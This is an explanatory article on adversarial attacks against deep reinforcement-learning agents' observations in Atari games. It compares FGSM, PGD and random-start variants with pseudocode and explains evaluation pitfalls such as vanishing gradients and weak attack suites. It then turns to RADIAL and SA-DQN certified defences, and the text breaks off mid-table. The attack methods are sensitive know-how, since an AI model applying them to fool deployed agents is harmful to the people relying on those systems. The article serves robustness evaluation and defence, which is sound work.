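# Testing robust reinforcement-learning agents with several attacks: FGSM, PGD and random-start variants compared

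## Attacks on an agent's observations and how a robustness score is read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. At each time step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment then moves to its next state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and it is well documented that a change to a neural network's input too small for a person to notice can flip its output. Researchers who study adversarial robustness look for such changes to learn how badly a trained agent can fail and whether a particular training method helps.

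The Atari game Pong is a useful running example. The agent controls a paddle, wins a point when its opponent misses the ball and loses a point when it misses. Play stops once either side has 21 points. The total reward an agent collects in one episode is its return, so the return in Pong ranges from −21, if the agent loses every point, to 21, if it wins every point. A well-trained agent that is not under attack consistently gets a return of 21 or close to it.

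Policies come in two common forms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. The Q-value is the reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with distant rewards discounted. Algorithms such as A3C and PPO instead train a network to output a probability for each action, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. For Atari games, the input is usually the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels with brightness rescaled to between 0 and 1, or 28,224 numbers in total.

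### What the attacker may do

The attacker sits between the game and the agent, and alters only the picture. If the true screen at time $t$ is $s_t$, the agent receives $s_t + \delta_t$ and acts on that, while the game carries on from the true $s_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t+\delta_t), \qquad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $p$ the rules of the game, and the middle condition means that no entry of $\delta_t$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in absolute value. The attacked return is the sum of the rewards over an episode played this way. The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, commonly 1/255 in Atari tests, which is one brightness level on an 8-bit screen. The attacker can use the full budget at every step. In Pong, the attack slightly alters the screen the agent sees without moving the real ball, and the agent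 may then move the paddle up when it should move it down.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard formal definition of this setting, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The state-adversarial version adds $B$, giving $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$. For each true state $s$, the set $B(s)$ contains every state the attacker may show the agent in its place, and an attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks one of them. In the paper's experiments, $B(s)$ is the set of all inputs within $\epsilon$ of $s$ in every entry, the same condition as above.

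In a toy example with three states, the attacker can make any state look like any other to the agent. The best policy without an attacker earns a discounted total of 100 from every state, but the attacker cuts this to 0. A policy that chooses its action by coin flip in every state earns 50 with or without the attacker, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what it observes. Tampering with observations can therefore reverse the ranking of two policies, and an agent can be perfectly robust but mediocre.

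The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The usual assumption is that the attacker has white-box access, meaning they have the network's weights and know how the defence works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend this assumption in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* by citing the old security principle that nobody should count on keeping a method secret. Robustness against a white-box attacker also implies robustness against one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold. The agent under attack, called the victim, keeps its weights fixed throughout the test.

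The attacker ultimately wants the agent to earn a low return, but most attacks pursue this indirectly, by changing the agent's next action. An untargeted attack is designed to cause any change from the agent's preferred action, while a targeted attack is designed to cause one particular action, such as the one the agent rates lowest. A frame of Pong doesn't come with a label for the correct move, so untargeted attacks usually use the agent's choice on the clean frame as the label and perturb the frame to change that choice.

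### Why image classification is a poor guide

Most of these methods come from work on image classifiers, where each image is independent and any wrong label is an error. An agent's observations are linked over time, and an action changed by an attack is not always a mistake.

An agent's actions affect what it encounters next, so errors can compound. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) exploited this in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their "enchanting attack", the attacker plans a sequence of actions that leads to a chosen state, then perturbs one frame after another to get the agent to take those actions. In three of five Atari games, the agent reached the chosen state more than 70% of the time when that state was fewer than 40 steps ahead.

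A changed action may also have no effect on the reward. Lin and colleagues show two moments from a game of Pong. When they perturb the frame at step 84, as the ball arrives, the agent switches from up to down and misses. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball is far from the paddle, does not affect the reward. Kos and Song (2017) point out in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* that Pong's six action codes have only three distinct effects (up, down, stay), so an attack can change the action without changing the paddle's movement. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, account for this in their training method by putting little weight on possible switches between actions with similar Q-values.

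The timing of an attack therefore matters a great deal. Lin and colleagues did as much damage as an attack on every frame while perturbing only 25% of frames on average, by waiting for moments when the agent strongly preferred one action over another. Kos and Song compared two attacks that perturbed about the same number of frames per episode. Perturbing every tenth frame (125 in all) did little, but perturbing only frames from which the agent expected a high reward (120) was very effective. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports in its summary of results that attacking one to three well-chosen steps is enough in Atari games.

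Robustness tables for agents report the average return under attack. The share of inputs on which an attack changes the answer is a sensible score for a classifier, but it is a poor measure of an agent's robustness, because changing one action at the wrong moment can affect the return more than hundreds of harmless changes.

### An attacked return is an upper limit

Suppose a Pong agent averages 15 under some attack. Its worst case, the lowest average return that any permitted attacker could force, cannot be higher than 15, because this attack is itself permitted and got the agent down to 15. It may well be lower. With $J(\pi,\nu)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under attacker $\nu$, and $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n$ for the attacks somebody actually ran:

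$$\min_{\nu} J(\pi,\nu) \;\le\; \min_{i} J(\pi,\nu_i) \;\le\; J(\pi,\nu_j) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

The left-hand term is the one researchers want to know. Zhang and colleagues prove that a strongest attacker exists for any fixed policy, and that finding it means solving another reinforcement-learning problem, in which the attacker's actions are the false states it shows the victim and its reward is the negative of the victim's. They also give an algorithm that computes the exact answer by checking every permitted substitute for every state. This is practical for a problem with three states but not for Pong, where a single input has 28,224 entries. Even if each entry could only stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, the number of permitted substitutes would have more than 13,000 digits.

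Evaluators run feasible attacks, which are systematically weaker than the strongest attacker. The common gradient attacks are greedy, meaning that they disturb the current action regardless of what happens later in the game. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also tested agents against attackers with a longer planning horizon. Methods that add a smoothness penalty during training failed increasingly often as those attacks became stronger or more frequent.

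An attack gives only an upper limit on an agent's worst-case score, so a low score proves fragility, but a high score might reflect either a robust agent or an attack that was too weak. Two of Zhang and colleagues' Pong agents kept a perfect score of 21 under ten-step PGD (projected gradient descent, which improves a perturbation in several small steps). One was trained with a technique called convex relaxation, and certified bounds on its network's outputs guaranteed that no perturbation within the budget could change any action it took, so its worst case is also 21. The other was trained against PGD, and the bounds guaranteed none of its actions, so its 21 shows only that this one attack failed.

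The natural remedy is to run several attacks, called an attack suite, against every victim and keep the lowest average return for each. This worst-across-attacks score is the tightest limit the suite can offer. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argues that the worst result matters because a real attacker picks the method that works, so even many good scores against weak attacks should not be reassuring. The table below uses invented numbers.

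| Average return in Pong (invented) | No attack | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 21 | 20 | 19 | −3 | −3 |
| Agent B | 20 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Under attack 1 alone, agent A looks much more robust than agent B. The average over the three attacks also favours A, by 12 to about 10, but the minimum favours B, by 8 to −3. The two minima come from different attacks, so no single attack would have produced both. Each minimum is only an upper bound: A's worst case is at most −3 and B's is at most 8. B may therefore not be better in the worst case, since a fourth attack might take it to −21.

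Real agents can also change rank depending on the attack. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of their robust method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and ran five attacks on each. The convex-relaxation version scored higher under random noise (3,709 against 3,080) and two other attacks. It scored lower under the two attacks that first learn their own estimate of the victim's future reward, and its lowest score across all five attacks was 1,224, against 1,403 for the other version. Each version's scores come from one trained agent, and PPO, the underlying algorithm, varies a lot between training runs, so the results are decent evidence about these two agents but weak evidence about the methods used to train them.

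Goodfellow shows that even the minimum can greatly overstate robustness. If two attacks each fool a classifier on a different one of two images, each attack alone succeeds on 50% of the images, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each image succeeds on 100%. Similarly, an attacker could switch methods between an agent's frames, while a test suite normally runs each attack for a whole episode. The minimum is also affected by sampling noise. The inequality above concerns expected returns, but published figures are averages over perhaps 10 or 50 episodes. The lowest of several noisy averages tends to be a little below the lowest true value, so small differences between minima deserve little weight.

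### From the first attacks to the need for a common test

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) was the first broad study of such attacks on trained agents. It covered four Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command) and three training algorithms, and attacked every frame with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes a perturbation in one step. A budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, often cut the return by half or more. Saving the frame as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase a change that small. DQN agents were more fragile than the others. Perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game also reduced performance, though less than those computed on the attacked policy.

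Kos and Song attacked an A3C agent in Pong and compared FGSM with random noise. Noise of up to 0.02 barely affected the agent's performance, while FGSM did serious damage at far smaller magnitudes. After they retrained the agent on perturbed frames, it could withstand FGSM, including at magnitudes not used in retraining. They warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still break the retrained agent.

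FGSM takes little computation, and Huang and colleagues chose it for that reason, accepting a somewhat lower success rate. It is enough to show that agents are fragile, because any successful attack is evidence of that. It is close to useless on its own for showing that a defence works, because a stronger attack may succeed where FGSM fails. Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only attack in an evaluation.

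Stronger attacks soon followed. Lin and colleagues used an iterative, optimisation-based method in 2017, and by 2018 others were applying multi-step gradient attacks to agents. Training methods intended to make agents robust appeared over the same period, each with its own test. Zhang and colleagues report that a 2017 adversarial training scheme by Behzadan and Munir raised the return under attack in Pong from −21 to −5. An agent that Zhang and colleagues trained in the same style scored −21 under their ten-step PGD attack. The difference may be due to the attack or to the training details.

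The comparison table from Zhang and colleagues has the same problem in one row, which covers an earlier imitation-learning method by Fischer and colleagues. That method has the highest score under attack on the game Freeway, 32.5 against 30.0 for the strongest of Zhang and colleagues' agents, but it faced a four-step attack while their agent faced a ten-step one.

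## How FGSM, PGD and random-start attacks compute a perturbation

The Freeway comparison tested one agent against a four-step attack and another against a ten-step attack. How much this difference matters depends on what the extra steps do, which is sometimes very little. With a common choice of step size, ten steps move a perturbation no further than four. FGSM, PGD and the random-start attacks all use the gradient of a loss function to find which way to change each pixel to lower the score of the agent's original action. They differ in where they compute that gradient and how far they then move.

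### Turning Q-values into a loss

A Q-network outputs one number for each action. Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat these numbers as logits, the raw scores that an image classifier converts into probabilities with the softmax function. If the attacker adds $\delta$ to the true frame $s$, action $a$ gets the probability

$$p_a(\delta)=\frac{e^{Q(s+\delta,\,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s+\delta,\,b)}}.$$

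Let $a^*$ be the action the agent would take on the true frame. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and a label that puts all its weight on $a^*$, which simplifies to

$$L(\delta)=-\log p_{a^*}(\delta).$$

The loss is close to zero when $a^*$ has nearly all the probability and grows as other actions become more likely, so the attacker looks for a $\delta$ within the budget that makes it large. The probabilities only give the attacker a smooth function to maximize, since a DQN doesn't use them to choose actions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) uses the same loss for its PGD attack on Q-networks. Networks trained with A3C or PPO already output probabilities, so the attacker can skip the conversion.

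An attack succeeds when it changes the agent's action, which happens once the margin $m$, the Q-value of $a^*$ minus the highest Q-value among the other actions, drops below zero. With two actions, the loss equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so raising the loss is the same as lowering the margin. With six actions, the two goals can differ slightly, because the probability of $a^*$ can fall to 20% and still be the highest of the six.

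### FGSM takes one full step

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once, at the true frame, and moves every input value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$s'=s+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(0)\big).$$

The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for an entry that is exactly zero. In pseudocode, where clip(v, low, high) replaces any value outside the range by the nearer end of it:

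```
FGSM(s, ε):
    a* = action with the highest Q(s, a)
    g  = gradient of L at δ = 0
    δ  = ε · sign(g)
    output clip(s + δ, 0, 1)        # keep valid brightness values
```

The formula comes from pretending that the loss is a straight line near the true frame. If $g_i$ is the slope for input value $i$, then

$$L(\delta)\approx L(0)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Each term in the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ has the largest allowed magnitude and the same sign as $g_i$, which is the perturbation FGSM computes. If the loss were linear, no permitted perturbation could increase it more, and further steps would waste computation.

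The same approximation helps explain why Kos and Song found random noise much weaker than FGSM. FGSM raises the loss by $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. An Atari input has 28,224 values, so at a budget of 1/255 the increase is about 111 times the average size of a slope. Noise of the same magnitude with random signs mostly cancels out. If the slopes are all of similar size, the noise typically shifts the loss up or down by about two thirds of one slope, which is smaller than the FGSM increase by a factor of 168, the square root of 28,224.

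For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $a^*$ in the loss with the desired action and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

FGSM's weakness is that it measures the slopes at a single point and uses them across the whole budget, even though in a real network, changing some pixels alters the effect of others.

### PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes

PGD takes $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient before each:

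$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi\big(\delta_k+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\delta_k))\big).$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the projection, which returns the perturbation to the allowed set. When the budget limits each input value separately, projecting just means clipping each entry to between −ε and ε. ("Descent" is a leftover from optimisation, where people usually minimise. The attacker here goes up the loss, or down the margin.)

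```
PGD(s, ε, K, α = ε/K):
    a* = action with the highest Q(s, a)
    δ  = 0
    repeat K times:
        g = gradient of L at the current δ
        δ = clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
        δ = clip(s + δ, 0, 1) − s
    output s + δ
```

The default step size of ε/K follows Fischer and colleagues, who define PGD as FGSM with a budget of ε/K applied K times, plus the projection. Under this definition, FGSM is PGD with one step, so an attack labelled "PGD" may be only FGSM. For example, Fischer and colleagues list a one-step attack during training as PGD with k = 1.

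A toy problem shows what the extra gradients are good for. Suppose an observation has only two input values, the attacker can change them by $x$ and $y$, the budget is 1, and the agent's margin is

$$m=0.3-0.2x-xy.$$

At the true observation, (0, 0), the margin is 0.3. The slopes of $m$ in the $x$ and $y$ directions are $-0.2-y$ and $-x$, which equal −0.2 and 0 at (0, 0). Raising $x$ lowers the margin, while changing $y$ appears to make no difference. FGSM therefore moves to (1, 0), where the margin is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the agent keeps its action.

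PGD with two steps of 0.5 first moves to (0.5, 0), where the margin is 0.2. The slope in the $y$ direction is now −0.5, so the second step raises both $x$ and $y$ and reaches (1, 0.5). The margin there is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the action changes. FGSM computes the gradient only at the starting point, and $y$ affects the margin only after $x$ has moved.

With steps of size 1/K, the end point in this example is always (1, (K−1)/K):

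| Steps (K) | Step size | End point | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (FGSM) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | −0.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | (1, 0.9) | −0.8 |
| 30 | 0.033 | (1, 0.97) | −0.87 |

The lowest margin in the allowed square is −0.9, at (1, 1). Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few recalculations. Going from 10 steps to 30 lowers the margin by another 0.07. This doesn't help against a DQN whose action has already changed, but it would help slightly against an agent that samples actions according to their probabilities, because a lower margin makes the original action less likely.

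### What more steps do not buy

Thirty steps of ε/30 and ten steps of ε/10 cover the same total distance, ε. If both attacks start from the true frame, neither can leave the allowed set, so clipping to the budget has no effect. The longer attack follows the curve of the loss more closely, but it can't move any farther from that frame.

A step size of $\epsilon/K$ also leaves no room to correct mistakes. If the slope for some pixel changes sign, so that $r$ of the $K$ steps go backwards, that pixel ends up only $\epsilon\,|K-2r|/K$ from its original value. With ten steps, three of them backwards, the attack moves that pixel by 40% of the allowed amount. A larger step size avoids this, because the attack can reach one limit early and still have enough steps left to turn round and reach the other. In the toy problem above, two steps of size 1 go to (1, 0) and then, after clipping, to (1, 1),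 the best point in the square. This takes two gradient computations, while thirty small steps stop just short of that point.

Small steps can also get stuck where one big step would succeed. Take a single input value with the margin

$$m=1-6.3x+15x^2-10x^3.$$

The margin falls from 1 at $x=0$ to 0.19 at $x=0.3$, rises to 0.51 at $x=0.7$, and then falls to −0.3 at $x=1$. FGSM goes directly to $x=1$ and succeeds. PGD stops at $x=0.3$, where the slope is zero, whether it takes ten steps of 0.1 or thirty steps of 1/30. PGD usually beats FGSM, but it isn't guaranteed to.

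A step count therefore means little without a step size, and papers don't always make the step size clear. Wu and Vorobeychik test their agents with 30-step PGD and a step size of 0.1, but give no unit. If the 0.1 refers to brightness values scaled from 0 to 1, each step is larger than every budget in their Atari tests, the largest of which is 25/255, or about 0.098. The first step from the true frame would then produce the same perturbation as FGSM, and the other 29 would make large jumps around the allowed set. If it means a tenth of the budget, the attack moves gradually, and its 30 steps add up to three times the budget.

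The same step size of "0.1" appears in their tests on Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. The code for these tests computes gradients on brightness values from 0 to 255. If 0.1 is in those units, 30 steps would move a pixel by at most three brightness levels, far less than the smallest budget tested, 10/255. The published scores are evidence against that reading. An attack that starts at the true frame and never reaches the limit would do the same damage at every budget, but an undefended agent's return in the game FruitBot falls from 2.4 at 10/255 to −0.7 at 20/255.

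### Random starts

Everything so far assumed that the true frame has a useful slope. Consider the margin

$$m=0.3-xy,$$

again with a budget of 1. The slopes are $-y$ and $-x$, and at (0, 0) both are exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM doesn't move. PGD doesn't move either, whether it has ten steps or ten thousand, because every step computes the same zero gradient at the same point. Both attacks report a margin of 0.3 and an agent that looks robust. But at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1) the margin is −0.7.

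Starting away from the centre solves this, with some luck:

- From (0.2, 0.1), raising either value lowers the margin. One full step of size 1 ends, after clipping, at (1, 1), and the attack succeeds.
- From (0.2, −0.1), the slopes tell the attacker to lower $x$ and raise $y$. One full step ends at (−0.8, 0.9), where the margin is 0.3 + 0.72 = 1.02. The attack has made the original action safer.
- From (0.2, −0.1) again, but with steps of 0.1, the first step goes to (0.1, 0) and the next to (0.1, 0.1). From there both values rise together. The margin turns negative at the seventh step, and after ten steps the attack is at (0.9, 0.9) with a margin of −0.51.

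In this problem, a full step succeeds from any start where $x$ and $y$ have the same sign. These starts cover half of the square, so ten independent starts would all fail less than once in a thousand attempts.

An attack with small steps recovers more easily from a bad start, but the steps must cover enough distance in total. From (0.9, −0.8), ten steps of 0.1 reach only (0.2, 0.2), where the margin is still 0.26. Fourteen steps of the same size are enough for the attack to succeed. The far side of the allowed set can be almost 2ε from a random start, so a step size of ε/K, which covers only ε over K steps, is too small when the attack starts away from the centre.

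A flat centre is not only a curiosity of toy problems. For networks that output probabilities, Wu and Vorobeychik describe a common loss that compares the policy's output on the perturbed frame with its output on the true frame. Suppose an evaluator implements this as the cross-entropy between the two full probability distributions, without first reducing the true one to a single action. The gradient at the true frame is then

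$$-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\delta\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}=-\nabla_\delta\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=-\nabla_\delta 1=0,$$

because probabilities always add up to 1. FGSM with this loss would leave every frame unchanged, for every agent, and give a perfect score to a completely undefended network. (Rounding errors might produce a few non-zero entries, but these would be meaningless.) Using the single chosen action as the label avoids the problem, as does a random start.

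A random start also makes the attacker random. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual gradient attacks depend only on the current state and the frozen network, so the same state always gets the same perturbation. They prove that the strongest attacker is deterministic too. A random start therefore helps the attacker only as an aid to its search, and it makes the measured return vary from run to run.

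### RI-FGSM, Multi and Multi-T

RI-FGSM combines a random start with a single gradient step. Wu and Vorobeychik took it from a 2020 method by Wong and colleagues for training image classifiers with little compute. They define it by citing that work and don't state how they draw the starting point. The pseudocode assumes the usual choice, drawing each entry uniformly from the allowed range.

```
RI-FGSM(s, ε, α):
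    a* = action with the highest Q(s, a)
    δ  = random, each entry uniform between −ε and ε
    g  = gradient of L at δ
    δ  = clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
    output clip(s + δ, 0, 1)
```

Their step size is α = 0.375 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale, which an appendix converts to 95.5 for code that uses 0 to 255. This step is larger than the full width of the allowed range, 2ε, which is about 0.2 at their largest Atari budget. Wherever the random start lies, a step of this size followed by clipping sends every entry with a non-zero slope to one of its two limits. For those entries, the starting point affects only where the attack measures the gradient. The result is the same kind of perturbation that FGSM produces, but based on slopes from a different point in the allowed set.

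A single random start may produce a weak attack, so Wu and Vorobeychik add two versions with 1,000 random starts. RI-FGSM (Multi) uses the first sample that changes the agent's action. RI-FGSM (Multi-T) uses whichever of the 1,000 samples makes the agent choose the action with the lowest Q-value.

```
Multi(s, ε, α, N = 1000):
    repeat up to N times:
        s' = RI-FGSM(s, ε, α)
        if the agent's action on s' differs from a*: output s' and stop
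    output the last s'              # assumed: the paper does not cover this case

Multi-T(s, ε, α, N = 1000):
    for i = 1 … N:
        s'_i = RI-FGSM(s, ε, α)
        a_i  = the agent's action on s'_i
    output the s'_i with the lowest Q(s, a_i)     # assumed: Q-values on the true frame
```

The difference matters because some changes of action do little harm. Suppose the Q-values on the true frame are 5.0 for up, 4.8 for staying put and 1.0 for down (invented numbers). Multi accepts the first sample that stops the agent from moving up. The new action could easily be staying put, which lowers the expected return by only 0.2. Multi-T keeps searching for a sample that makes the agent move down, which would lower it by 4.0.

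The published definitions, which Wu and Vorobeychik repeat in the instructions for their code, don't specify whether Multi-T ranks actions by their Q-values on the true frame or on the perturbed ones. The true frame makes more sense, because the action an agent picks on a perturbed frame always has the highest Q-value on that frame, and the attack has distorted that value. The definitions also don't specify which loss RI-FGSM uses at test time. In training, Wu and Vorobeychik use a loss that lowers the average Q-value of the agent's likely actions, instead of the cross-entropy above. Anyone who reimplements these attacks has to make both choices and should report them.

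If each random start independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of 1,000 starts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^{1000}$. This is over 99.99% for $p$ = 1% and 63% for $p$ = 0.1%. Restarts can therefore turn an attack that almost never works into one that almost always does, but only if some starting points can lead to a successful attack.

### When gradients vanish

The cross-entropy loss has a weakness when the gap between Q-values is large. With two actions, its gradient is

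$$\nabla_\delta L=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_\delta m.$$

The fraction is 0.27 for a margin of 1, about 0.00005 for a margin of 10, and about 0.000000002 for a margin of 20. In exact arithmetic, the size of the fraction wouldn't affect FGSM or PGD, because they use only the signs of the gradient's components, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a sign.

In the single-precision arithmetic that most neural networks use, however, the probability of the preferred action typically rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17. The part of the gradient that would lower the preferred action's Q-value then becomes zero, and the attack only tries to raise the Q-values of the other actions. At a margin of around 100, the rest of the gradient also rounds to zero, and the attack stops changing the perturbation, though the agent may be no more robust than before. For example, multiplying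 all of the agent's Q-values by 1,000 would leave its play unchanged but might well make it appear immune to PGD. Dividing the Q-values by a constant before the softmax corrects this, as do some other loss functions.

A second cause lies in the network itself, and rescaling can't fix it. These networks are usually built from ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input and so have zero slope there. If all the units connecting the pixels to the output are off around the true frame, the Q-values are locally flat, and so is any loss computed from them. A larger change to the frame might turn some units back on.

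Researchers call gradients "obfuscated" when they give an attacker little useful information even though harmful perturbations exist. Wu and Vorobeychik found this in agents trained on computed bounds of the network's output. One of these training methods produced a Pong agent whose gradients were nearly zero almost everywhere. They don't attribute the problem to either of the two mechanisms above, but it led them to add the three random-start attacks to PGD.

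If an agent earns exactly the same return with and without an attack, the attack may have stalled. Some of the agents Wu and Vorobeychik trained this way on another Atari game, RoadRunner, had the same average return and standard error under 30-step PGD as with no attack. The game's random seeds were fixed during testing, so identical figures over 20 episodes almost certainly mean that PGD never changed an action that mattered. Real robustness could also explain this, but not for several of these agents, whose returns fell sharply under random-start attacks with the same budget.

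When the gradient is exactly zero, RI-FGSM outputs its random starting point. Multi and Multi-T then just try 1,000 samples of random noise, which is a weak attack on an input with 28,224 values. Random starts help when the flat region is small enough to escape, or when the gradients are usable elsewhere in the allowed set, but they don't help much against a network that is flat throughout.

### Cost per frame

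An attack's computation is naturally measured in gradient evaluations, each a forward and a backward pass through the network. Wu and Vorobeychik average over 20 episodes of at most 10,000 steps each, so testing one agent at one budget involves up to 200,000 frames.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per frame | Maximum for 200,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 200,000 |
| RI-FGSM | 1 | 200,000 |
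| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 2 million |
| PGD, 30 steps | 30 | 6 million |
| RI-FGSM (Multi) | 1 to 1,000 | 200 million |
| RI-FGSM (Multi-T) | 1,000 | 200 million |

Multi and Multi-T also need a forward pass for each sample, to check which action the agent would take. Multi stops at the first success, so it needs little compute against a fragile agent and the most against a robust one. The practical gap between restarts and steps is smaller than it appears in the table, because a graphics processor can handle many random starts at once, while each PGD step can start only after the previous one finishes. PGD can also use restarts, but each start requires K gradients.

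This computation is manageable in a final test but a serious burden in training, where the attack has to run repeatedly on a changing network. Wu and Vorobeychik call PGD a major bottleneck there. They trained on single RI-FGSM perturbations instead and stored these for reuse. On Procgen, a training run took about 10 hours for FruitBot with RI-FGSM and 34 hours for Jumper with ten-step PGD, on the same type of graphics card. The games differ, so these figures are only a rough indication of how much time the attack adds.

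### Why a suite mixes families

In Jumper, Wu and Vorobeychik used ten-step PGD because they found RI-FGSM ineffective. In FruitBot, agents in training sometimes scored almost perfectly against RI-FGSM at the largest budget but were still vulnerable to 30-step PGD. They stopped training at that point because RI-FGSM no longer produced useful examples and further training made the agents less robust. A plausible explanation is that the agents had learned to resist the particular perturbations that a single step finds.

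On FruitBot, PGD exposed a weakness that RI-FGSM missed, while on RoadRunner, RI-FGSM exposed one that PGD missed. Both results fit the toy problems. A single step fails when the loss is curved, whether it starts at the true frame or at a random point. PGD started at the true frame fails if the loss is flat there, however many steps it takes, and it can also get stuck in a shallow dip along the way. Restarts can get past both the flat spot and the dip, but this depends on where the random starts land, and each start in Multi or Multi-T still gets only one gradient.

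An evaluator with limited computing time should choose attacks that fail under different conditions. Adding 30-step PGD to ten-step PGD raises the number of gradients computed per frame from 10 to 40, but the two attacks run nearly the same search when both start from the true frame with a step size of ε/K. Ten-step PGD from three random starts needs 30 gradients per frame, as many as 30-step PGD alone, and can find perturbations that neither of the other attacks would reach, provided its steps are large enough to cross the allowed set.

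Even in a mixed suite like this, the attacks share blind spots. They all rely on the victim's gradients, so a network that is flat nearly everywhere can weaken them all. They also choose each perturbation for its effect on the current action. Multi-T tries to pick a harmful action, but it estimates harm from the victim's Q-values. If those values are wrong, it may miss the action that would lose the game.

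## RADIAL: a ten-step attack compared with a bound on the worst case

A gradient attack searches for a perturbation that works. The opposite approach calculates which actions any permitted perturbation could cause, then measures the agent's score when it takes bad ones. Oikarinen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) reported both kinds of score for the same Atari agents. The two scores are almost identical for some agents, but for others the score under attack is close to the agent's normal return while the worst-case score is the lowest the game allows.

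### How RADIAL and SA-DQN train an agent

RADIAL, short for Robust Adversarial Loss, is Oikarinen and colleagues' training method. Its main rival was SA-DQN, the Q-learning version of Zhang and colleagues' method. RADIAL relies on certified bounds, which are intervals guaranteed to contain a network's output for every perturbation within the budget. It computes them with interval bound propagation, which starts from the range each pixel may take and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. The result is a lower bound $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ and an upper bound $\overline{Q}(s,a)$ for each action. If the interval for the preferred action lies entirely above the others, no permitted perturbation can change the agent's choice. RADIAL penalises any overlap:

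$$L=\kappa L_{\text{standard}}+(1-\kappa)\sum_y D_y\,\max\!\big(0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y)-\underline{Q}(s,a)+\tfrac12 D_y\big).$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $D_y$ is the amount by which its Q-value exceeds that of action $y$ (or zero if it doesn't), and $\kappa$ sets the balance between playing well and resisting perturbations. The $\tfrac12 D_y$ inside the brackets sets a target gap between the intervals, and this gap is larger when the two actions differ more in value.

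SA-DQN adds a different penalty to the standard loss. For each frame, it considers the perturbed version on which some other action gets furthest ahead of the preferred action $a^*$:

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}.$$

The penalty stops falling once $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ on every permitted frame, with the same $c$ for all states. Zhang and colleagues either use PGD to search for the worst permitted frame or use convex relaxation to compute an upper limit on the other action's lead over $a^*$. The SA-DQN scores in the RADIAL comparison closely match those of the convex-relaxation version.

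### The comparison at three budgets

Oikarinen and colleagues used the same four games as Zhang and colleagues and trained every robust agent for a budget of 1/255. They ran untargeted ten-step PGD on every frame at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255, and averaged each score over 20 runs. The A3C agents always took their most probable action during these tests. The last two columns below show the Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) and the action certification rate (ACR), both at 1/255.

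| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD-10, 1/255 | PGD-10, 3/255 | PGD-10, 5/255 | GWC | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Standard DQN | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| | Standard A3C | 1,109.0 | 1,102.5 | 534.5 | 115.0 | 0.5 | 0.000 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,213.0 | 1,130.0 | 1,196.5 | 0.976 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348.0 | 1,182.5 | 1,344.5 | 0.981 |
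| | RADIAL-A3C | 1,036.5 | 975.0 | 949.0 | 712.0 | 851.5 | 0.718 |
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
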